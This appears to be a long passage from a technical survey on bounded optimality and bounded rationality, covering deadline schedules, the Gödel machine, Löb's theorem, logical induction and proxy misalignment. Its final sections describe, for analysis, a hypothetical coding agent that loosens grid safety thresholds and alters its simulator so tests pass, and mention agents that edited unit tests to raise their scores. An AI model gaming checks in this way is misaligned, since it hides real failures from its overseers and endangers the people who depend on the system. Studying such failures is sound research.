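The slow procedure becomes the best choice once the machine is more than three times faster. A proof of bounded optimality therefore has to specify the machine, and it may not hold after a hardware upgrade.

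### When the deadline is uncertain

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for episodic environments. Each episode requires one decision and ends when the agent acts. The environment then resets to a random state that doesn't depend on what the agent did, so a program that does better in single episodes also does better over a lifetime. This simplification excludes traps and plans that take several actions.

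If the agent knows its deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain but a signal marks its arrival, the agent acts on the best answer it has so far when the signal comes.

For example, let delay cost nothing, but let the deadline fall at a random moment in the next 20 seconds. The best single procedure is again the middle one, worth 0.80 × 19/20 = 0.76. Running all three from quickest to slowest is better:

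- The quick procedure contributes 0.60 if the deadline comes after 0.1 seconds, which is worth 0.597 on average.
- The middle one improves the answer by 0.20 if the deadline comes after 1.1 seconds, which adds 0.189.
- The slow one improves it by a further 0.15 if the deadline comes after 11.1 seconds, which adds 0.067.

The total is about 0.853.

With many procedures, the difficulty is deciding which to include. It never helps to run a procedure after a better one, because the agent would ignore its answer, so only sequences in order of increasing quality matter. With forty procedures that still leaves over a trillion sequences. The paper's algorithm avoids checking them all by filling in a table whose entry $S(i,t)$ is the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$:

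$$S(i,t) = \max_{k<i}\left[\,S(k,\,t-t_i) + (q_i - q_k)\,P(\text{deadline after } t)\,\right]$$

Here $t_i$ and $q_i$ are the running time and quality of procedure $i$, and $k=0$ means that no procedure has run yet. The second term is the same kind of improvement as in the list above. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of procedures, multiplied by their total running time. That total can be very large when running times are long compared with the unit of time. John Binder proved that an algorithm that can only look up the deadline probabilities one at a time needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. Faster algorithms exist for uniform and exponential deadlines.

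The paper's example is a simulated machine that sorts letters by zip code. It can use any of 40 neural networks, which take between 1 and 40 seconds to read a zip code, and the slower networks are more accurate. It must finish with each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the bounded-optimal sequence of networks earned about 7% more utility per second than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The difference grew when letters arrived less regularly. These figures depend on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured.

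They also consider designers who have to learn the procedures from examples. If each learned procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is off by at most $\varepsilon_q$, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon_q = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

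### Four times faster

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to details that computer scientists usually ignore, such as whether a program could save one instruction. They compare algorithms by how running time grows with the size of the problem and disregard constant factors. Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. Let $V_n^{\ell}(k)$ be the lowest value that program $\ell$ earns in any environment of complexity $n$ on a machine $k$ times as fast as the original. The program is **asymptotically bounded-optimal** if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

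$$V_n^{\ell}(k) \;\ge\; V_n^{\ell'}(1) \quad \text{for every program } \ell' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

A program meets the relaxed criterion if, on a machine faster by some constant factor $k$, it matches the best program for the original machine. In the three-procedure example with a fixed penalty for delay, "always use the slow procedure" passes with $k = 2.5$, because its net value is then 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. "Always use the quick procedure" fails for every $k$, because its value never exceeds 0.60. The relaxed criterion therefore accepts a program whose net value is only 0.45 on the machine its owner actually has.

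In return, the designers don't need to know how urgent the agent's decisions will be. They can have the agent run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then for four, and so on. An interruption does the most damage just before one of these runs finishes. Just before the 15th second, for example, the agent has completed runs of one, two and four seconds and loses almost eight seconds of work. A program designed for that deadline would have used almost all 15 seconds, or 3.75 times as long as the agent's longest completed run. One run later the ratio is 31/8, or about 3.9, and it approaches four but never reaches it. On a machine four times faster, the combined program is therefore at least as good at every moment as a program designed for that moment. If the separate programs are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the machine must be faster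 by four times the largest of their speed factors.

Doubling is the best choice. If each run is $b$ times as long as the last, the ratio approaches $b^2/(b-1)$, which is 4 for $b = 2$ and 4.5 for both $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, cite a proof that no schedule of any kind on a single processor beats four. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach it. With $m$ processors, Bernstein and colleagues show that the best possible factor is

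$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten. The baseline program uses only one processor, so the improvement comes from extra hardware.

The combined program still needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal when it arrives is enough. If delay instead makes acting less valuable, the program can't tell from its own answers when more computation stops being worthwhile, so Russell and Subramanian give it a target quality at which to act. Forecasts of the deadline can also help. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) computes schedules that do as well as possible if the forecast is right while keeping the worst-case ratio below a chosen limit, and revises them as new forecasts come in.

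### Finding the program and certifying it

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says he wanted a definition of intelligence that would necessarily have a solution. Bounded optimality has one because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be at least as good as all the others. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, warns that bounded optimality may be impossible to achieve in some cases. The two claims are compatible, since a best program can exist without anybody being able to find it. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of program memory has about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs, a number with some 20 million digits.

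The proofs for the mail sorter don't require this search because they compare only sequences of networks from a given list. They don't rule out that a forty-first network, or a completely different kind of program, would sort letters better on the same machine.

Certifying a program without such a restriction requires a proof that no other program does better, and such proofs are notoriously difficult. Russell and Subramanian show that for ordinary computing problems, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when no algorithm has a better worst-case running time by more than a constant factor. One of their examples is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody has even proved that every algorithm for it needs more than polynomial time. If somebody wrote an asymptotically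 bounded-optimal program for it, nobody could currently certify it.

Which procedure is best also depends on the weights given to the environments, just as Bayes-optimality does, and limiting the agent's computing power doesn't determine those weights. Suppose each second of delay lowers the score by 0.05 in one environment and by 0.01 in another, and the agent can't tell which it is in before acting. The slow procedure scores 0.45 in the first and 0.85 in the second, while the middle one scores 0.75 and 0.79. The slow procedure is best if the first environment has a weight below 1/6, and the middle one is best if the weight is higher.

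A proof that a program is bounded-optimal reveals less about an agent's intentions than a proof that the agent maximises a goal function given its beliefs. Russell and Subramanian judge a program purely by what it does. It need not represent the utility function, and the best program for a small machine may be a collection of reflexes in which an inspector would find no goals or beliefs. A foolish action does not refute the proof either. Russell argues that it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for a bounded system, only which configuration does best on average. A bounded-optimal program may make a serious mistake in a rare situation because the computation needed to avoid it would have lowered the program's average performance.

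### How good the best program is

The best program for a machine can still perform badly. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting computing time can make performance arbitrarily worse on some decision problems. For example, one problem can be solved perfectly in a number of steps proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the length of the input, but every program restricted to $n^2$ steps does arbitrarily worse on it. The theorem assumes a maximum program length, which can be set as high as one likes.

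The proof relies on a classical result about computation, the time hierarchy theorem. A construction in *Looped Actor* (2026) shows how such a problem can work:

1. Some of the situations the agent can face contain the full text of a program.
2. In such a situation, the right action is the opposite of the one that program would choose there, if it chooses within $n^2$ steps.
3. Any program that always finishes within $n^2$ steps will choose wrongly when the text it faces is its own.
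4. A program with more time can simulate the text it is given and then do the opposite.

*Looped Actor* combines these rare, difficult situations with frequent easy ones. A program that stops early on the easy ones can then be optimal while using little time on average.

This environment is as artificial as the "buddy environments" that make every policy Pareto optimal, so it doesn't show how much extra computation helps on ordinary tasks. To test that, Ghugare and colleagues trained neural networks that repeat the same block of calculations before acting, which allows more computation without adding parameters. On 31 tasks, including puzzles and simulated robot control, more repetitions generally improved performance, although in the puzzle-like tasks performance often peaked at five repetitions. On tasks longer than those in training, these networks also did better than ordinary networks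 with up to five times as many parameters. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that networks with too little computing time learn rules of thumb that fit the training tasks but fail on longer ones, and a second theorem describes problems where this happens.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead measures the shortage by the length of the shortest hint, or additional input, that would let the agent reach a required performance within a given amount of work. The paper defines this length as the task's difficulty. Everything the agent does counts as work, including reading observations and deciding what to compute. Giving the agent a larger work budget never makes the required hint longer.

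### People as bounded-optimal agents

Psychologists have applied the same definition to people. In **resource-rational analysis**, as set out by Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, the machine is the brain and the programs are the mental strategies it can carry out. For a single decision, the best strategy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of the time and effort used}]$$

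which is how the three procedures got their net values. Researchers first state what problem some mental ability solves, then make assumptions about the operations available to the mind and what they cost. They derive the best strategy under those assumptions and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, they revise the assumptions and repeat.

The method can explain habits that look irrational. Someone who wants to win at least \$5 and is choosing among seven gambles may take the second without looking at the rest, because all its prizes are above \$5. For some problems where gathering information uses resources, taking the first option that is good enough is the bounded-optimal strategy. The method can also show where people do worse than they could. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn points for speed and accuracy, they collect more evidence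 than the best strategy requires.

People don't solve this optimisation problem before each decision, since that would take more effort than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it already. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues object that this only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argues that, in a related theory where the mind has a toolbox of simple rules, adaptation would need astronomical resources to guarantee even minimal rationality. Evolution may have found good strategies without any guarantee, but experiments would have to test whether it did. The objection matters for machines too, because Russell and Subramanian expect learning to play a large part in finding good programs.

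A more practical weakness is that modellers are free to revise their assumptions. With enough adjustments to the mind's supposed operations and the resources they use, almost any behaviour could be made to look optimal, much as every policy maximises some utility function. Russell himself says that people's so-called mistakes can look like the product of a well-designed program "if you make enough assumptions". Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a method for building models, not a finished theory of how people think. A model's good fit is more convincing when independent measurements have fixed the resource demands beforehand.

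Researchers now also apply the idea to software. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) treats the extra text that language models generate before answering as a form of resource rationality. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), AI alignment researchers have adopted it because the people whose wishes an AI system should follow have limited cognitive abilities. A person who always uses the quick procedure in the table may be losing more than 0.22 for every second of delay, thinking more than four times as slowly as the table assumes, or making a mistake. An assistant that sees only the choice can't tell which explanation is correct, and it would have to help differently in each case.

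## Costs of deliberation, proof search and resistance to exploitation

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for its machine, but usually nobody can find it. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards that an agent can meet by following a known procedure. One subtracts a penalty for deliberation from the value of the result. Another lets the agent act, or rewrite its own program, only when it has a proof that doing so is worthwhile. A third requires that no efficient rival can exploit the agent without limit.

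### Acting before the proof is finished

Ordinary probability theory assigns every theorem a probability of 1, even if nobody has proved it yet. An agent that must act before it finishes calculating needs a probability between 0 and 1. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) shows how to get one from an unfinished proof.

Their program tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by searching for a counterexample, which is a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Write $w$ for "the conclusion follows" and $S$ for "no counterexample so far". If the conclusion follows, there is no counterexample to find, so $P(S \mid w) = 1$ and Bayes' rule gives

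$$P(w \mid S) = \frac{P(w)}{P(w) + P(S \mid \neg w)\,(1 - P(w))}$$

Horvitz and Klein ran the program on 750 random problems, and the conclusion followed in 30% of them. In the others, the program had a 20% chance of completing 40% of the search without finding a counterexample. An agent that has searched that far and found none should therefore assign the conclusion a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68. A heuristic that reorders the search finds counterexamples sooner, which raises this probability to 0.84.

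The **value of computation** is the expected utility of acting after more computation minus the expected utility of acting now. The net value is this difference minus the utility lost to delay. Suppose that acting on a conclusion yields a utility of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, while a safe alternative always yields 0.75. If the conclusion has a 0.68 probability of being true, an agent acting now should take the safe alternative. If the agent first finishes a search that settles whether the conclusion is true, its expected utility is 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.92, so finishing is worthwhile if the delay reduces utility by less than 0.17.

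An agent that evaluates only the next step of the search would stop too early here. If that step reveals a counterexample, the agent takes the safe alternative, as it would have done anyway. If it doesn't, the probability rises by too little to reach 0.75. The step therefore has no value, and the agent stops if there is even the smallest penalty for delay. Horvitz and Klein give a formula for longer stretches of search, but they note that researchers have typically looked only a short way ahead to keep the calculation manageable.

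The agent stops at the right time on average if its problems resemble the ones that supplied the frequencies, and if deciding when to stop takes negligible time. The method also requires knowing how much of the search remains. This is hard to determine in first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some", because the search space can grow during the search.

### A price for leaving the default

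Ortega, Braun and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) that subtracting a penalty for thinking can't be a complete solution. Choosing what to compute also takes computation, and penalising that computation creates a further choice that takes computation, and so on.

Their alternative charges the agent for how far deliberation moves its choice probabilities. The agent starts with a default policy that takes action $x$ with probability $Q(x)$, and it ends with probabilities $P(x)$ that maximise the **free energy**:

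$$F[P] = \sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if $P$ equals $Q$ and positive otherwise. A higher $\beta$ reduces the penalty for departing from the default.

The logarithm comes from treating deliberation as a random search. If a share $p$ of the options is acceptable, the agent needs $1/p$ random draws on average to find one. Ortega and colleagues want a cost that changes continuously with $p$, rises as $p$ falls, and adds across the stages of a two-stage search. Only a positive multiple of $-\log p$ meets these conditions. The cost of finding one option in a million is then only twice that of finding one in a thousand, although it takes a thousand times as many draws. If the agent is short of time, this cost seems too low for difficult searches.

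To find the best $P$, define

$$P^*(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{P^*(x)}{Q(x)} + \log Z\right]$$

If we substitute this into the free energy, the terms with $Q$ cancel and leave

$$F[P] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{P^*(x)}$$

Only the last sum depends on $P$. It is also a divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when $P = P^*$. The solution is therefore $P^*$, which multiplies each default probability by an exponential of the action's utility.

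If two actions have utilities 1 and 0 and the default gives them equal probability, the agent picks the better one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$, which is 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 5$. This probability approaches 0.5 as $\beta$ goes to zero and 1 as $\beta$ grows, so ordinary expected-utility maximisation is the limiting case in which deliberation carries no penalty. If the default instead gives the better action a probability of only 0.01, the agent picks it 60% of the time at $\beta = 5$, rather than 99%.

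An agent can choose in this way without calculating $Z$. It draws an action $x$ from the default, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(x) - U_{\max})}$, and otherwise draws again. The expected number of draws depends on how utility is distributed under the default, not on the number of options. The agent must know the highest available utility, $U_{\max}$, or an upper bound on it.

The derivation guarantees the best trade-off between utility and this particular cost, assuming a single number can represent every limit on the agent's time, memory and energy. It doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids bad actions. At $\beta = 5$, the agent still takes the worse action with probability 0.67% per decision, which gives a 49% chance of taking it at least once in 100 decisions. If that action is a disaster, its utility has to reflect this. Lowering the utility from 0 to −1 cuts the probability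 to about 0.005% per decision.

### AIXItl

The argument for seeking proofs about cognition is that people can reason exactly about programs, so an agent might also reason exactly about its own options. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, chooses among all programs up to length $l$ that take at most time $t$ per cycle. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will earn.

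Following the program with the highest reward estimate would be foolish if the estimates could be too high. Hutter's summary of the theory, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore requires that no policy's estimate exceed its true expected reward. Before acting, AIXItl checks whether each string of $L$ bits encodes a proof that some program never overestimates its expected reward. It discards all programs without such a proof. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

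By construction, AIXItl's claim in every cycle is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of honesty. Hutter's theorem ranks programs by these justified claims, not by the reward they earn. Suppose one program would earn 0.9 but can justify a claim of only 0.2, and another both claims and earns 0.3. AIXItl follows the second. The theorem also does not cover honest programs whose honesty cannot be proved, or can be proved only at greater length. The programs estimate their rewards using AIXI's universal prior, so a bad choice of universal machine also distorts their claims.

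The setup takes time of order $L^2 \cdot 2^L$, and each cycle takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. Even at the tiny length of 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ programs. The proofs are typically much longer than the programs, so the setup takes longer still.

Another condition is that a program must be able to continue what other programs have started. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of chess, where it is hard to take over another player's game halfway through. Two programs that would each win alone may lose if AIXItl keeps switching between them.

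### The Gödel machine

AIXItl can never improve its own slow search for proofs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, removes this restriction. A Gödel machine starts with any ordinary program for dealing with its environment and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial program, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

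$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{carry on as before})$$

When the machine finds a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The rewrite may even change the utility function, but only if the change is provably better under the old one.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the alternative, carrying on as before, includes continuing to search, so its utility already counts every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Suppose the machine will run for 1,000 cycles and now earns 0.2 units of utility per cycle. It finds a rewrite that earns 0.5 per cycle but ends the search. If continuing would yield a rewrite that earns 0.9 per cycle after 100 cycles, waiting earns 20 + 810 = 830 against 500, so there is no proof that rewriting now is better. If the better rewrite would take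 900 cycles to find, waiting earns only 180 + 90 = 270, so the machine should rewrite itself now. "Globally optimal" therefore means that rewriting now is better than waiting, and the new program may still be far from the best one for the machine.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. The rewrite will help in the real world only if the axioms about the environment are true.

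A Gödel machine may also never find a proof, in which case it runs its initial program forever. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much either if no proof exists. His reply seems to overlook that engineers adopt many improvements after testing them, without a proof. His machine could use test results as evidence, but only if its axioms allow it to prove that the evidence is good enough.

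In simple cases the proof may be short. Suppose AIXItl is the initial program and the environment gives a reward for each lever press. AIXItl gets no reward during its long setup, and a short proof can show that it is better to interrupt the setup and start pressing.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent that acts on proofs has trouble accepting proofs from a copy of itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the problem, which he adapts from work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A machine may perform some action once it has proved a statement $A$ in a formal system $S$. It builds an assistant that uses the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine now knows that $A$ is provable in $S$. To conclude that $A$ is true, it needs the further step

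$$\text{if } A \text{ is provable in } S, \text{ then } A$$

Löb's theorem states that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove "if $A$ is provable, then $A$" only for statements $A$ that it can already prove. The machine therefore cannot trust the assistant's proofs in general and must check the whole proof line by line, even though it already knows what the check will show. The same limit applies to its own proofs. It may have a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists but be unable to conclude $A$, because the proof of $A$ is too long to write out.

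Designers could let the machine act on "$A$ is provable" as well as on $A$. This solves both cases, but not when the condition for acting covers infinitely many instances, such as "no step of this plan will ever break the rule". The machine may prove that every instance is provable and still be unable to prove the general statement. No consistent system of this kind can always make that inference, because it could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

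This makes some of the Gödel machine's rewrites harder to justify. Doubling the proof searcher's speed is one example, though Schmidhuber suggests that its benefit may be easy to prove. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are improvements, and the machine can't prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true. It doesn't need such a proof to justify starting to press a lever.

Weaver avoids the obstacle by adding a new predicate, "assertible", to the system. A statement is assertible, roughly, if there is a perfect justification for it. Every true statement $A$ implies that $A$ is assertible, but the system has no rule for inferring $A$ from the fact that $A$ is assertible. The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and Weaver shows that it never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible if the original axioms are true. A machine permitted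 to act on assertible statements can then rely on its assistant. Its designers still have to accept the original axioms without a proof from within the system.

Agents that reason about knowledge instead of proof face the same obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

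### Logical induction

An agent that can't wait for proofs could instead use probabilities that resist exploitation. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed **logical induction** as a way to do this when reasoning about mathematics with limited computation. Each day, a logical inductor sets prices for tickets that pay \$1 if a given mathematical statement is true, and these prices serve as its probabilities. It must set them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

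Suppose the inductor prices tickets on "this distant binary digit of π is 1" at 0.70. As far as anyone can tell, the digits behave like coin flips, so a trader who sells these tickets gains 0.20 on average and could grow rich by betting a small share of its money each time. To prevent this, the prices must approach 0.50.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

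An agent also can't simply maximise expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, because it would need to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by judging the agent only on the rewards it receives.

### Bounded inductive rationality

In their model, the agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems. In round $t$ it sees a finite list of options, picks one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other options are undefined. The agent aims only for a high reward in the current round.

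Options may be difficult to evaluate. One might pay 1 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is 1, and another might pay 0.6 for certain. An ideal Bayesian would calculate the digit, which no real computer is likely to manage. An option's payoff may also depend on the agent's own choice. In the "Simplified Adversarial Offer", option 0 pays 0.5, and option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program picks option 0 and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows all logical facts can't choose consistently, because whichever option it knows it will pick, the other is worth more.

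Besides picking an option, the agent states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. It competes with every **hypothesis** in a chosen set, such as all those computable within a given time limit. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ in every round. The agent is a **boundedly rational inductive agent** if it meets two conditions.

**No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards:

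$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

**Coverage.** The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where $h_t > e_t$. It may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if tests justify this. A test is a round in which the agent picks the recommended option. If $M$ is the set of test rounds, the hypothesis has the record

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T}(r_t - h_t)$$

and this record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

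Neither condition is enough alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it does, and no hypothesis can outbid an agent that always estimates 1. To meet both conditions, an agent has to earn the rewards that reliable hypotheses predict.

Suppose an agent must choose in each round between betting on a new distant digit of π and taking a certain 0.6. The hypothesis "take the 0.6, and expect 0.6" is always correct, so its record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least 0.6, and to avoid overestimating it must earn at least 0.6 on average. If nobody can predict the digits and the bet pays 0.5 on average, the agent must take the certain option in nearly every round. If the certain option pays only 0.4, hypotheses that recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 0.5 lead the agent to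 bet instead. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 falls short by 0.4 per test on average, so its record is about −40 after 100 tests, and the agent may go on rejecting it.

By the same reasoning, an agent facing the adversarial offer learns to take option 0 almost always, because "Take option 0, and expect 0.5" is always right and option 1 gives no reward whenever the agent takes it.

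An agent could not guarantee low regret here without randomising, because option 1 would have yielded a reward of 1 each time it took option 0. Even with randomising, low regret can be a poor aim. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem where the reward depends on how likely the agent is to choose a certain action. Always choosing that action earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while never choosing it earns 0.25 with no regret.

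They prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least as high as the payoff guaranteed by any option, if an efficient program can identify the option and calculate the guarantee. So a money pump can't keep extracting money from an agent that could walk away, although it may succeed for a while. A similar theorem covers options that pay out at random, or unpredictably enough to look random to the agent.

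The guarantee is weaker when two such agents play each other. Each earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed action, but almost any outcome above that minimum is possible. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, they may learn to cooperate or may end up earning barely more than 0.2 each.

### An auction that takes for ever

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose their wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can eventually afford another test. In one scheme, hypothesis $i$ gets $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$.

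The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance distributed, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round. But under this scheme, some hypotheses can't win an auction for a very long time. Suppose the agent's estimate stays at 0.5 and the tenth hypothesis has a way to earn 0.6. That hypothesis can't win until its allowance adds up to more than 0.5, which takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds. For the hundredth hypothesis, the number of rounds has over 2,000 digits. Another scheme could be faster, but with infinitely many hypotheses, there will always be some that don't yet have enough allowance to win.

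The definition has the same limitation whatever the agent's design, because both its conditions, like asymptotic optimality, concern only what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, and that learning in the limit is the most one can ask for. Bounded optimality does define the best use of a given machine, but designers still have to find it.

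The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then keep rejecting the hypothesis without testing it.

Endless testing is as risky here as endless exploration was for the robot at the top of the stairs. If a hypothesis always recommends driving down the stairs and promises a reward of 1, the robot must test it infinitely often as long as its own estimate keeps falling below 1.

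## When the goal or the world model is wrong

A robot with nothing left to learn can still cause harm if the score it maximises omits something people value or if its world model doesn't include the robot itself. In either case, a proof that it maximises expected value could still be correct.

### What the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. The robot gets a proxy, meaning a stand-in objective, that depends only on those. The model assumes that:

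- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- The attributes share limited resources, so raising any of them uses some up.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable value.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Let every floor be 0, and let the system start with high diversity and well-being:

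| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps until its value reaches 10, and then does harm. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy removes two points of diversity and well-being. A system too weak to get past the second row would therefore serve its designers better than one that reaches the last. The last row is still Pareto optimal if we compare the four attributes instead of environments, because any increase in diversity or well-being would require a decrease in revenue or engagement. It lies on a curved edge, so only weights of zero on diversity and well-being select it.

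Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

This may be tolerable if the floors are harmless. The second theorem gives the exact condition under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, for any level of utility one names, every large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility down to that level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the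 resources it uses, and the resources needed per unit never shrink towards zero.

Two attributes, $x$ and $y$, are enough to show this. Let $x + y$ be at most 0, and let utility be $(1-e^{-x}) + (1-e^{-y})$. The world starts at $x = y = 0$ with a utility of 0, and the robot maximises $x$. If $y can fall no lower than −5, the robot raises $x$ to 5, which adds 0.99 to utility, and lowers $y$ to −5, which subtracts 147. If $y$ can fall to −10, the loss is about 22,000. If utility were $x + y$, moving resources from one attribute to the other would do no harm.

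One remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the table this would leave almost nothing to improve, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. The robot would also have to leave alone things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, always including the attributes for which resources currently do the most good. Revenue and engagement would then stay in the proxy until all four attributes reached 5, and the person would then stop the robot. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly between revisions and doesn't interfere with them.

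### Competence as the source of danger

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed goal defined by outcomes becomes dangerous when the agent pursuing it is highly competent. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and stays there, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world into something useless to people.

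Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. They compare this to recent reports of agents that changed unit tests to raise their benchmark scores.

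They also prove a lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain about the true objective:

$$\text{information in bits} \;\ge\; \frac{D}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over environments. $D$ measures how far the required performance lies above what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary goal. If the required value is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is also one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

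That isn't much data, but Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they think specifying even one outcome could take terabytes. For $D$ to be that large, the 0.01 would have to be replaced by a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other or, in a second version, nothing about outcomes in a different group. We can safely assume that people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next, so the bound may greatly overstate how much designers have to specify.

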